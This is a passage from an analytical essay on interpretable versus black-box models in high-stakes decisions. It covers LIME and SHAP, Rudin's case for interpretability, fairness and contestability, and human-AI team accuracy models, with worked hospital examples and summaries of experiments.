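In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) explain two of the most popular methods. The first is called LIME. If a black box refuses a man named Steve a loan, LIME builds a simple linear model that would also refuse him and presents that model's weights as the explanation. Steve might learn that a higher income would have helped.

Those weights hold only for applicants close to Steve, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. Suppose a black box calculates a patient's percentage risk from blood pressure $x$ as

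$$r(x) = 5 + \frac{(x-120)^2}{100}$$

Patients with pressures of 90 and 150 both have a risk of 14%. In a linear explanation for the patient at 90, each extra unit of pressure would lower the risk by 0.6 points, while in one for the patient at 150 it would raise the risk by the same amount. Both explanations are correct locally, but a doctor who applied either one to patients in general would make serious mistakes.

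The other method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing costs. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi that costs \$10 for Alice alone, \$15 for Bob alone and \$20 for both. If Alice books first, she adds \$10 and Bob adds \$10. If Bob books first, he adds \$15 and Alice adds \$5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of \$7.50 and Bob \$12.50. In SHAP, the passengers are the model's inputs, and the fare is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The shares add up to that difference, but they don't show how the black box combined the inputs.

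### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's objection that an imitation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere applies directly to LIME. She also argues that even a faithful explanation can leave out nearly everything that matters. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, but they don't show how the network used those parts. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same for a single photograph of a dog.

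Black boxes also make it hard to add outside information. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. But a judge who can't read the formula might assume that the score already includes it.

Rudin's positive argument is that interpretability can increase accuracy. She draws on her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data were messy and included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large improvements came from reading the results, finding false assumptions about how the data had been generated, and reprocessing the data.

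This is one team's experience, with no comparison team that used black boxes, but it is plausible to anyone who has worked with messy records. It supports using interpretable models during development. Once the data were clean, the team could still have trained a black box on them, so it would have needed another reason to stop at the interpretable model.

Rudin would put the burden of proof on people who want to use a black box. In her 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she considers two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

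I don't see how London could object to the stricter rule, since it never requires anyone to give up accuracy. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to look for the interpretable model. Rudin notes that companies profit from keeping models secret, so a vendor has little reason to search hard, and outsiders often lack the data. The rule also wouldn't apply to the hospital, whose black box is 3.4 percentage points more accurate than its points score. The milder rule would still be useful there, because the hospital would learn how many extra errors the points score makes before deciding whether to accept them. I think the milder rule is better, and both sides of the dispute have reason to want the information it would provide.

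### The defence of post-hoc explanations

Many critics of post-hoc explanations have been harsher than Rudin. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article by Babic and others, argued that explanations of medical black boxes provide only "ersatz" understanding, and warned against requiring them. One study found that explanation methods gave reassuring results for untrained networks. If an explanation looks equally good whether or not the network has learned anything, a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the network.

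Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, a paper for the *Hastings Center Report*, accept that these explanations are approximations. They argue that approximations can still help in three ways:

- Users can get better at predicting how a model's output will change when its inputs change, which is a practical kind of understanding.
- Doctors and AI together can sometimes make more accurate decisions, although Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made decisions worse.
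- Doctors can use them as part of the evidence for a decision, along with information about who built the system, what data they used and where it is known to fail.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations compare them to idealised models in science, from which people learn a great deal despite knowing that the models are false. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a doctor usually doesn't know for which patients a post-hoc explanation fails. A physicist who ignores air resistance, by contrast, knows that the result will be fairly good for a cannonball and useless for a feather.

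Explanations are also easier to interpret for some kinds of data than for others. Cinà and colleagues point out that if a method highlights the kidney in a scan, a doctor can't tell whether the network recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. If the method picks out glucose or body mass index in a patient's records, the doctor at least knows what the input means and can ask whether it should matter for this patient.

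Much of the dispute depends on the alternative. If a points score is as accurate as a black box on a table of patient data, Rudin is right that nobody gains by choosing the black box and then explaining it. For chest X-rays, the choice is usually between a black box with an approximate explanation and the same black box with none. An explanation that is sometimes wrong may still be better than none. DeGrave and colleagues' discovery shows how useful explanation methods can be to researchers, but their use by a doctor with ten minutes per patient needs separate evidence.

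Hatherley and colleagues don't claim to have solved opacity, and they reject the idea that it is a single problem with a "silver bullet" solution. In *Data over dialogue* (2025), Hatherley adds that post-hoc methods can't yet settle the conflict between accuracy and interpretability, and that researchers' interest in explanation has led them to neglect justification.

### Fairness in sharing scarce treatment

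Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. A black-box model predicts that Ann would gain nine years of life from the transplant and Ben eight, so the hospital gives Ann the liver. Ben might accept losing to someone who was sicker or had waited longer. But if the hospital can tell him only that the model ranked him second, he can't judge whether the decision was fair.

*“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) uses liver transplants to argue against London. Rueda and colleagues agree that accuracy is central if justice means getting the best results from limited resources. But a fair procedure also has to be accountable, transparent and free of bias, and they think an unexplainable algorithm threatens all three. Grote reports a more specific requirement from Babic and colleagues (2021), that a fair triage algorithm has to use clinically meaningful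 variables. That would rule out ranking patients by an accidental feature of their records, even one that predicted survival.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu now argue that a model can be trustworthy without an explanation if it is reliable and people can justify its use. They distinguish a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which is what makes the act right. An American appeals court checks whether a trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. It doesn't usually try to discover the judge's true motives. Similarly, they think what matters in allocating organs is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable.

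One of their examples suggests a problem with this argument. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust it, which they take to prove that understanding a system isn't enough for trusting it. That is true, but people would distrust this system because they could see the rule. In a black box, the same factor or a stand-in for it could go unnoticed until an auditor happened to test for it. The comparison with courts has a similar gap, because an appeals court can examine the reasons a trial judge gives, and a black box doesn't give any.

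Still, a fair procedure may not need a fully interpretable model. The transplant service could publish a rule that ranks patients by expected years gained, with extra points for time spent waiting, and use the black box only to estimate the years. Ben could then challenge the rule without understanding the estimate, though he would also need some assurance that outsiders had checked the black box's inputs and its accuracy for patients like him. The case for an interpretable model is much stronger if the black box produces the ranking itself, because the model is then the allocation policy and Ben has no stated rule to challenge.

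### Contesting an error

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to understand the decisions made about them and to stand up for their own interests. An important part of self-advocacy is being able to contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes contestability from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which means telling people what they can change to get a better decision next time.

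An explanation can tell someone how to get a different decision without revealing that the original decision was based on an error. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records include a debt she has already repaid. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan if her income had been \$5,000 higher. This counterfactual explanation may be true of the model, and it gives her recourse, since she could look for a better-paid job. But it doesn't mention the debt, so she doesn't learn that the bank made a mistake.

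Such mistakes may be very common when a model has many inputs. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, the share of defendants with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

Most of these errors might not affect the score, but a defendant can't know that without some way to check.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. The woman could check whether the model would have approved her loan without the debt. If so, she would have strong grounds for an appeal. This works with a black-box model, but she needs to see the facts the bank holds about her, have the model rerun with the corrected facts, and reach someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

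An interpretable model would make all this easier, because she could do the calculation herself. This matters because, as Huang and Grote point out, contestability leaves the affected person to find the error, while developers and decision-makers have to show that the model is reliable. She would also need to know the criteria to argue that the bank shouldn't count a particular fact at all. A list of the inputs and a clear statement of the policy might be enough, though an interpretable model would be better evidence of how the bank actually weighs the inputs.

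Vredenburgh's critics reply that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than people apply to other institutions, and that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use the explanations. The second criticism also applies to some interpretable models. Few patients could tell whether the 56 graphs in a pneumonia model were reasonable, though almost anyone can check a list of three rules.

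### Grote's critique and who needs to understand what

Grote suspects that simple models appeal partly because people like simplicity. Scientists and philosophers often prefer simpler theories because they seem more elegant or closer to the truth, but that preference doesn't give a hospital a reason to buy a simpler model. He would ask what an opaque model prevents people from doing, and in medicine he finds two main problems. People can't easily tell whether the model will work in new places, and doctors can't tell when to overrule it.

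This leads him to defend interpretable models conditionally. Strong interpretability by design, his term for using simple model forms throughout, may not be feasible in medicine. He has more hope for neural networks with some interpretable parts, such as the mammography network that compares lumps with earlier cases. He seems too pessimistic about simple models for tables of patient data, where they usually lose little accuracy, but he is probably right about images, which are his main examples.

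Grote also doubts that explanations of individual predictions serve patients best. He would rather patients learn in general terms how the model works, from doctors or consent forms. Cinà and colleagues similarly expect different people to need different techniques.

| Person | What they need to understand | Does this require an interpretable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which patterns the model uses, and whether they come from the illness or from how people treated patients and collected data | Often the best tool, though a readable model of the same data or a post-hoc method can reveal some errors |
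| User | What the model predicts, what it leaves out and when to overrule it | It can help, if the user has time to read it |
| Auditor | How well the model works for different groups and places, and whether it uses unacceptable inputs | Not for measuring accuracy, but it helps in finding faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Person affected | The rule behind the decision, the facts used and how to appeal | Usually not, unless the model itself is the rule |

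One model can suit some of these people better than others. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has 4,456 terms, so a doctor would see only the ones that matter most for each patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top terms showed 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year, which a doctor could easily understand and check against the patient's history. An auditor looking for another error like the asthma one would still have thousands of terms to search.

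## How the question changes when a person makes the decision

When a model only advises, the hospital should judge it by team accuracy, meaning the accuracy of the decisions doctors make with its help. It should therefore compare the decisions its doctors make with the points score and with the black box. The black box is 3.4 percentage points more accurate on its own, but its advice may not improve decisions by that much, because doctors can ignore good advice and reject bad advice. A less accurate model could still lead to more accurate decisions if doctors made better use of it.

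### Why better predictions may not bring better decisions

Fazelpour argues against the common assumption that any accuracy lost in the model is also lost in the decisions. London seems to make this assumption in defending accuracy. The assumption can fail for three reasons.

Measures of accuracy and interpretability may not track what people care about. In a well-known case, developers wanted to predict how much care patients needed and used their healthcare spending as a substitute. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could become more accurate about spending without getting better at finding sick people. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them, although the simplicity was meant to win their trust.

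How the parts of a decision system combine also matters. Research on human groups has found that a group's performance isn't strongly correlated with the performance of its members, and that the best group may leave out the best individual. A weaker expert who notices different things may add a lot to the work of a first expert, while one who makes the same mistakes adds little. Fazelpour concludes that a less accurate model can help the person and model perform better together.

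A test on a fixed data set measures a model's accuracy at one point in time, but developers may update the model after users have formed habits around the old version. An update can raise overall accuracy while introducing errors in the cases where users had learned to rely on the model.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) apply similar reasoning to medicine. They turn London's phrase against him, arguing that always preferring the more accurate black box could itself be a "lethal prejudice", because patients benefit only if doctors interpret the output well and act on it. They draw on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make even a small mistake, and people who find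 it opaque. Doctors using a black box could easily fit all three descriptions.

Doctors may also want something other than the most accurate answer. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists saw AI as a way to find suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then examine themselves. One said it "doesn't have to be very accurate". For that purpose, knowing why the AI marked an area may be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

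The most debatable step in Hatherley and colleagues' argument is the claim that a preference for interpretable models gives designers a reason to build them even if the preference is only a prejudice. That is true if nobody can change the preference. But if a two-hour course would persuade doctors to use the black box, it would be strange to build a less accurate model to suit them. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that the preference may be justified, and that argument doesn't depend on whether doctors can be persuaded to change it.

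Both arguments show that a less accurate model could lead to better decisions, but not how often it does. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that this may happen "under some conditions". A hospital can't tell from either argument whether its own points score meets those conditions.

### A formula for the person and the model together

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, make some of these conditions precise. They treat the evidence about a case as a pool of separate clues, which in the simplest version are all equally informative. The doctor has some of the clues and the model has some, and they may share a few. Her accuracy with the model's advice then depends on four things:

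- **Capability** is the strength of each side's evidence, written $\tau_H$ for the human and $\tau_A$ for the AI. It grows with the number of clues.
- **Overlap**, $\lambda$, is the share of the model's clues that the doctor already has.
- **Awareness**, $\hat\alpha$, is how far she allows for that overlap. At 1 she sees it correctly, and at 0 she treats everything from the model as new.
- **Trust**, $\hat\beta$, multiplies the weight that she would otherwise give to the model's evidence. At 1 she applies no discount, and at 0.5 she halves the weight.

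A person or model with capability $\tau$, working alone, is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the hospital's figures of 76.0% for the doctors ($\tau = 1$), 80.7% for the points score ($\tau = 1.5$) and 84.1% for the black box ($\tau = 2$).

To combine the evidence, the doctor adds up two numbers, $\ell_H$ for her own clues and $\ell_A$ for the model's. Each is positive if those clues suggest that the patient will deteriorate and negative if they suggest the opposite. She decides by the sign of $w_H\ell_H + w_A\ell_A$. If $p = \hat\alpha\lambda$ is the overlap she perceives, the weights are

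$$w_H = \frac{\tau_H - p\,\tau_A}{\tau_H - p^2\,\tau_A}, \qquad w_A = \hat\beta \times \frac{(1-p)\,\tau_H}{\tau_H - p^2\,\tau_A}$$

If she ignores overlap completely, the weights are simply 1 and $\hat\beta$, and her accuracy with the model is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_H + \hat\beta\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\,(\tau_H + \hat\beta^2\tau_A + 2\hat\beta\lambda\tau_A)}}\right)$$

The last term under the square root is the penalty for counting shared clues twice. Suppose a patient is breathing fast, and both the doctor's own judgment and the model's warning reflect this. The warning then leads her to count the fast breathing again, as if it were new evidence.

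A doctor with full awareness and full trust always does at least as well with the model as the better of the two would do alone. In this theory, then, a team that does worse than one of its members does so because of how the person uses the advice. For a doctor who ignores overlap, Kong and colleagues derive two thresholds for the AI's capability. With $c = 2\hat\beta - 1$, they are

$$\tau_{\text{low}} = \tau_H\left(1 - \frac{2(1-\lambda)}{\hat\beta}\right), \qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = \tau_H \times \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2 + 8\lambda\hat\beta}}{4\lambda\hat\beta}$$

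A doctor and an AI working together do better than either alone when the AI's capability is between two thresholds, $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and $\tau_{\text{high}}$. Below $\tau_{\text{low}}$, the doctor does best alone, and above $\tau_{\text{high}}$, the AI does. More overlap between the doctor's knowledge and the AI's raises $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and lowers $\tau_{\text{high}}$, which narrows the range of AI capability where the team does best.

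The lower threshold is above zero only if $\lambda > 1 - \hat\beta/2$, so a weak AI lowers a doctor's accuracy only when the overlap is high enough, given how much she trusts it. For example, an AI with a capability of 0.5 is right 69.1% of the time. If the doctor already has 90% of its clues and trusts it fully while ignoring the overlap, her accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.3%.

Raising trust increases both thresholds. It helps people benefit from a strong AI but makes a weak and redundant one more harmful, so full trust is not always the best target.

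### What users of chat assistants did

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and said how confident they were, then saw an answer from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

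| | AI alone | Workers with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The AI's help raised accuracy across both groups from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o still did worse than GPT-4o alone, while the difference between workers with Llama and Llama alone was small enough to be due to chance. Estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They behaved almost the same way with both assistants, although one was much better.

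Overlap was low, at 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. It also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to nearly zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to measure precisely how aware of it they were.

Kong and colleagues also simulated workers using a statistical rule to choose between their own answer and the AI's, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning, which the rule couldn't do. If this is right, being able to examine advice is most useful when the adviser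 is often wrong. However, they didn't test this explanation separately, and a language model's fluent reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### The hospital's two models

The same formula can compare the hospital's two models. Suppose the doctors already have 20% of each model's clues and ignore this overlap. Suppose also that they trust the black box at 0.285, like the ChatBench workers, but trust the points score at 0.8 because they can see how it works. They would then be right for 82.7% of patients with the black box and 84.0% with the points score, even though the points score is less accurate on its own.

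This result depends on the difference in trust. The table shows the teams' accuracy when the doctors trust both models equally.

| | Black box | Points score |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| Doctors with the model, trust 0.285 | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Doctors with the model, trust 0.8 | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| Doctors with the model, full trust | 86.2% | 84.2% |

At each level of trust in the table, doctors do better with the black box than with the interpretable model. Fazelpour calls it a category mistake to consider a model's properties apart from the people who use it. That is slightly too strong, because if doctors would use both models in the same way, accuracy is still a good reason to prefer the more accurate one.

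The hospital would only need to raise its doctors' trust in the black box from 0.285 to about 0.4 to remove the difference between the teams. Full trust would put the black box two points ahead. With full trust, the doctors would lose only about 0.1 points by ignoring the overlap, whereas with their current low trust they lose another 3.5.

The hospital could also let the black box decide alone. It would be right for 84.1% of patients, the same as doctors using the points score. In this example, choosing the readable model improves accuracy no more than leaving the doctor out does, though a hospital may have other reasons to keep a doctor in charge.

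The trust figure of 0.285 comes from online workers using chat assistants to answer test questions, and Kong and colleagues warn that such estimates may not carry over to medicine. The 0.8 is an assumption, but it could be much lower without changing the result, since the points score gives the better team as long as doctors' trust in it is above about 0.44. However, nothing in ChatBench shows that being able to read a model raises trust at all, and the decision-tree study that Fazelpour cites suggests that it can lower it.

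The assumption of equal overlap may be even less secure. A short points score uses signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure, which any doctor at the bedside already knows, whereas a black box might use thousands of readings the doctor has never looked at. If the score's overlap were 0.5 instead of 0.2, doctors using it would be right for only 80.9% of patients, compared with 82.7% for the black box. Because they can read the score, they might notice the repetition and allow for it, but even with full awareness they would reach only 81.4%. The score loses its advantage once its overlap exceeds about 0.32.

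The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that both outcomes are equally common. Most hospital patients don't deteriorate, so the exact percentages are illustrative.

### Training a model for the team

If team accuracy is the goal, developers can try to train for it directly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, developed an early version of this idea. They imagined a user who either accepts the model's recommendation or spends time solving the case herself. If she is right with probability $a$, a mistake costs $m$ times as much as a correct decision gains, and solving the case costs $k$, she should accept whenever the model's confidence is at least

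$$a - \frac{k}{1+m}$$

For example, suppose a person can either accept the model's recommendation or solve the case herself. She is always right, but solving a case uses up half the value of a correct decision, and a mistake loses as much as a correct decision gains. She should then accept the recommendation when the model's confidence is at least 75%. The model's mistakes below that threshold do no harm, because she solves those cases herself. Developers can therefore let the model get worse on those cases if this makes it better or more confident on the cases she will accept.

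Bansal and colleagues trained models for this purpose on two artificial data sets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. When predicting hospital deaths, a linear model lost 0.4 points of accuracy, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760. The expected score gives more credit for a correct answer when the model is more confident in it. A more practical score, which counted only whether the final decisions were right and what they cost, fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It also fell on the other three real data sets, and for both kinds of model tested. The paper is a good demonstration that the most accurate model need not be the best adviser, but no people took part, and it didn't produce a better adviser for real use.

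*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models users more realistically. It assumes that people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When unsure, they are more likely to follow an AI that has agreed with them in the cases where they felt confident. An AI trained only to make up for people's weaknesses may contradict them too often in those cases, and so lose their trust when they need its help. The paper proposes training two AIs, one to agree with people where they are confident and one to be right where they are not, and showing users the advice of whichever AI is more confident.

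They tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the final decisions using data on real people's accuracy and confidence. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Training goal | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
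| Team accuracy, with a single AI | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialised AIs | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The single AI trained for the team was 4.9 points less accurate than the standard one, but its team was 1.8 points more accurate. This is the effect Fazelpour described, though in a simulation. The pair of AIs, by contrast, produced the best team but was also by far the most accurate AI, and it would have done 7.5 points better without the people. The researchers had stopped training the AIs at roughly human accuracy to leave room for people to contribute, so a hospital with a much stronger model might see a smaller benefit or none.

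None of these models had to be interpretable, and a black box can also learn to give advice that suits its users. Training a model for team performance is therefore an alternative to interpretability as well as a reason to look beyond accuracy.

### Updates that break users' expectations

People who work with a model for months learn when to rely on it, and a more accurate model can make that knowledge obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose model predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she still trusts its predictions for them.

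Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers playing a game in which an AI, Marvin, labelled objects as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead get the right answer another way, but earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects Marvin tended to mislabel, such as blue squares.

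Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more when the new version failed only on some of the old problem cases, such as small blue squares. But when it failed on new kinds of object, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The loss might shrink with more practice, but a doctor who sees a particular kind of patient once a month could take years to get that practice.

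Bansal and colleagues measured the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models on 200 cases, then retrained them on 5,000. Accuracy, measured by AUC, rose every time, but the new models made errors on 24% to 60% of the cases the old ones had got right. Penalizing new errors during training improved compatibility, often with little loss of accuracy.

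An updated model can have a high compatibility score and still introduce a high error rate for one group of patients. In the readmission example, the old model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 980. Even if the old model was right about all 20 patients the new one gets wrong, the compatibility score is 930 out of 950, or 97.9%. But if those 20 are among 100 elderly patients for whom the old model was always right, the doctor now relies on a model that is wrong for one in five of them.

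Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when an update adds new data. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, they simulated updates using records of 78,475 emergency visits. The original model predicted which patients the hospital would admit, and the update added laboratory results, which some patients didn't yet have. After the update, the 20% of patients ranked at highest risk included more of those who needed admission overall. But they included only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% when the researchers retrained the model on the old inputs. In a second hospital's records, the corresponding figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

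A doctor who used the list to decide whom to see first could miss a sick patient only because nobody had tested his blood, even though his condition hadn't changed. The problem appeared in linear models as well as boosted trees, so using a simpler model didn't prevent it. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss while barely worsening the rest of the list.

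Interpretable models might still help users adjust, because a hospital can show doctors which points or rules have changed. But these models need their own checks, because an updated tree can make the same prediction about a patient by a different route. A doctor who relied on the old route may be confused even though the accuracy and compatibility scores look fine. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) argues for measuring the compatibility of trees' explanations separately.

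### When the team can beat both of its members

Complementarity, in which the team decides better than either the person or the model alone, requires the two to have different strengths. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates two limits that Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022. They divided cases into kinds and assumed that, within each kind, the team's error rate lies between those of the person and the model. Complementarity is then impossible if neither the person's nor the model's error rate varies from one kind to another, or if one of the two does at least as well as the other on every kind. For example, if the black box beat the doctors on every kind of patient, no way of dividing the work could improve on using the black box alone.

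Kong and colleagues' teams can avoid this limit because the doctor and the model combine the strength of their evidence for each patient. But Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if a person's and a model's errors are too strongly correlated, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. A conversation that produces new ideas could still beat the better member, because the result covers only the combining of existing answers.

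Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a condition that a hospital can check from its own records. Suppose the doctor always accepts an answer on which she and the model agree. Her accuracy with the model is then

$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \text{share of right overrides} - \text{share of wrong overrides}$$

The doctor and model together are more accurate than the model alone only if the doctor is right more than half the time when she overrides it, and more accurate than the doctor alone only if the model is right more than half the time when she switches to its answer. If both conditions hold, the team is more accurate than either one alone.

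Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Only three achieved complementarity, meaning that doctors using the AI did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. Radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with an AI that was right 80% of the time. They kept their own answer in 440 cases when the AI disagreed, but were right in only 202. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions, however, were right in 954 of the 1,205 cases in which they overrode the AI. They were right 80% of the time with the AI, compared with 77% alone and 73% for the AI alone.

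In all four studies that failed to achieve complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and in all three that succeeded, it was slightly less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. It may also be that a more accurate AI is simply harder to beat. Several of the AIs were simulated, and seven studies are too few to separate the explanations. The doctors in the four unsuccessful studies still did better with the AI than without it, so advice can help even without complementarity.

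Complementarity doesn't require an interpretable model either. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with help from a language model whose calculation nobody could follow. The model had received recommendations from a standard planning formula. People working with it scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 for the better of two alternatives, the language model with the formula or people with the formula.

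### What interpretability would have to add

The points score is right for 34 fewer patients per 1,000 than the black box. By Campagner and colleagues' formula, the score can lead to better decisions only if doctors' overrides, counted as right ones minus wrong ones, add at least 34 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients with the score than with the black box. In the example with trust of 0.285 and 0.8, overrides add 33 correct decisions with the score and remove 14 with the black box. The difference of 47 is enough to make up for the score's lower accuracy.

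When a model supports a person's decision, choosing a less accurate model can therefore be justified, which comparing the models' error rates alone would not show. But anyone who defends an interpretable model on these grounds has to show that being able to read the points score changes what doctors do, and that this change improves their decisions by more than the model's lower accuracy worsens them. It isn't enough to show that doctors understand the score, like it or use it more often.

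Even then, the hospital should ask whether it could change doctors' behaviour as much without giving up the more accurate model. If doctors trust the black box too little, the hospital could train them, show them how the model performed when earlier doctors disagreed with it, or let them practise on old cases with known outcomes. These methods might fail, but they would need to raise trust only from 0.285 to about 0.4 to remove the points score's advantage.

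Training doctors to use the black box is a weaker substitute for interpretability if their problem is knowing which warnings to reject, because they can't learn that from the black box's track record. They can sometimes learn it by reading the points score, for example when the points come from low urine output in a patient whose kidneys have already failed. This is the best reason to expect interpretability to improve decisions, though showing doctors how uncertain the black box is about each patient might achieve some of the same benefit. To test whether interpretability helps, the hospital would have to compare doctors using the points score with doctors trained to use the black box. If the second group were untrained, a benefit that a short course would have provided could be mistaken for a benefit of interpretability.

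## Whether people decide better with interpretable models

A large experiment on readable models found that people understood them better but didn't make better decisions with them. Most other experiments test post-hoc explanations of black boxes. These explanations usually add little to the model's advice, although some groups of doctors have gained a few percentage points. Telling people how confident the model is, or combining their judgement with the model's by a fixed rule, has often worked at least as well.

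### What an explanation could add

An explanation can only improve a decision if the person would otherwise have got something wrong. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this idea into a measurement. They compare people with an ideal reasoner, an imaginary person who knows exactly how every piece of evidence relates to the outcome and always makes the best choice. They then calculate

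$$\begin{aligned}
\text{best possible gain} &= R_X - R_\varnothing\\
\text{gain still available} &= R_X - R_D\\
\text{observed gain} &= B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}
\end{aligned}$$

where $R_X$ is the ideal reasoner's average score with all the evidence about each case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the score with none of it. $R_D$ is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only what people decided without the explanation. The two $B$ terms are people's actual scores with and without it.

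In the hospital example, half the patients deteriorate, so a guess that ignores the individual patient is right 50% of the time. An ideal reasoner with every clue available to the doctors and the black box would be right 87.3% of the time, a best possible gain of 37.3 points. Even with their low trust in the black box, doctors who see its warnings without an explanation are already right for 82.7% of patients, so an explanation could add at most 4.6 points. If it raised their accuracy to 84.0%, the observed gain would be 1.3 points, a little over a quarter of those 4.6 points.

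The best possible gain in decision quality is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision and the evidence. Before showing anyone an explanation, researchers can estimate both this maximum and the gain still available. If either is close to zero, there is little point in running the experiment.

Guo and colleagues also proved that an explanation doesn't help an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and prediction. Suppose the black box gives a warning and the explanation is that the patient is breathing fast. The ideal reasoner already knows the breathing rate and the warning, and could have worked out the explanation from them, so it adds no information about the patient. The warning is also redundant for someone who has all the inputs and knows what they mean.

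An explanation has to work by making up for doctors' limited attention. A doctor can't study thousands of readings, but she may notice a falling blood pressure if the explanation points to it. She can also check the reasons given against her own knowledge to judge whether the warning is likely to be right. Both require her to know something already, because someone who doesn't know which signs matter can't tell a good reason from a bad one.

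The proof assumes that the person has all of the model's inputs. If the black box uses a laboratory result that the doctor hasn't opened, she can learn about it from an explanation that mentions it, but also from a screen that displays it. She could also learn from a readable formula how strongly each sign predicts deterioration, which the proof assumes the ideal reasoner already knows.

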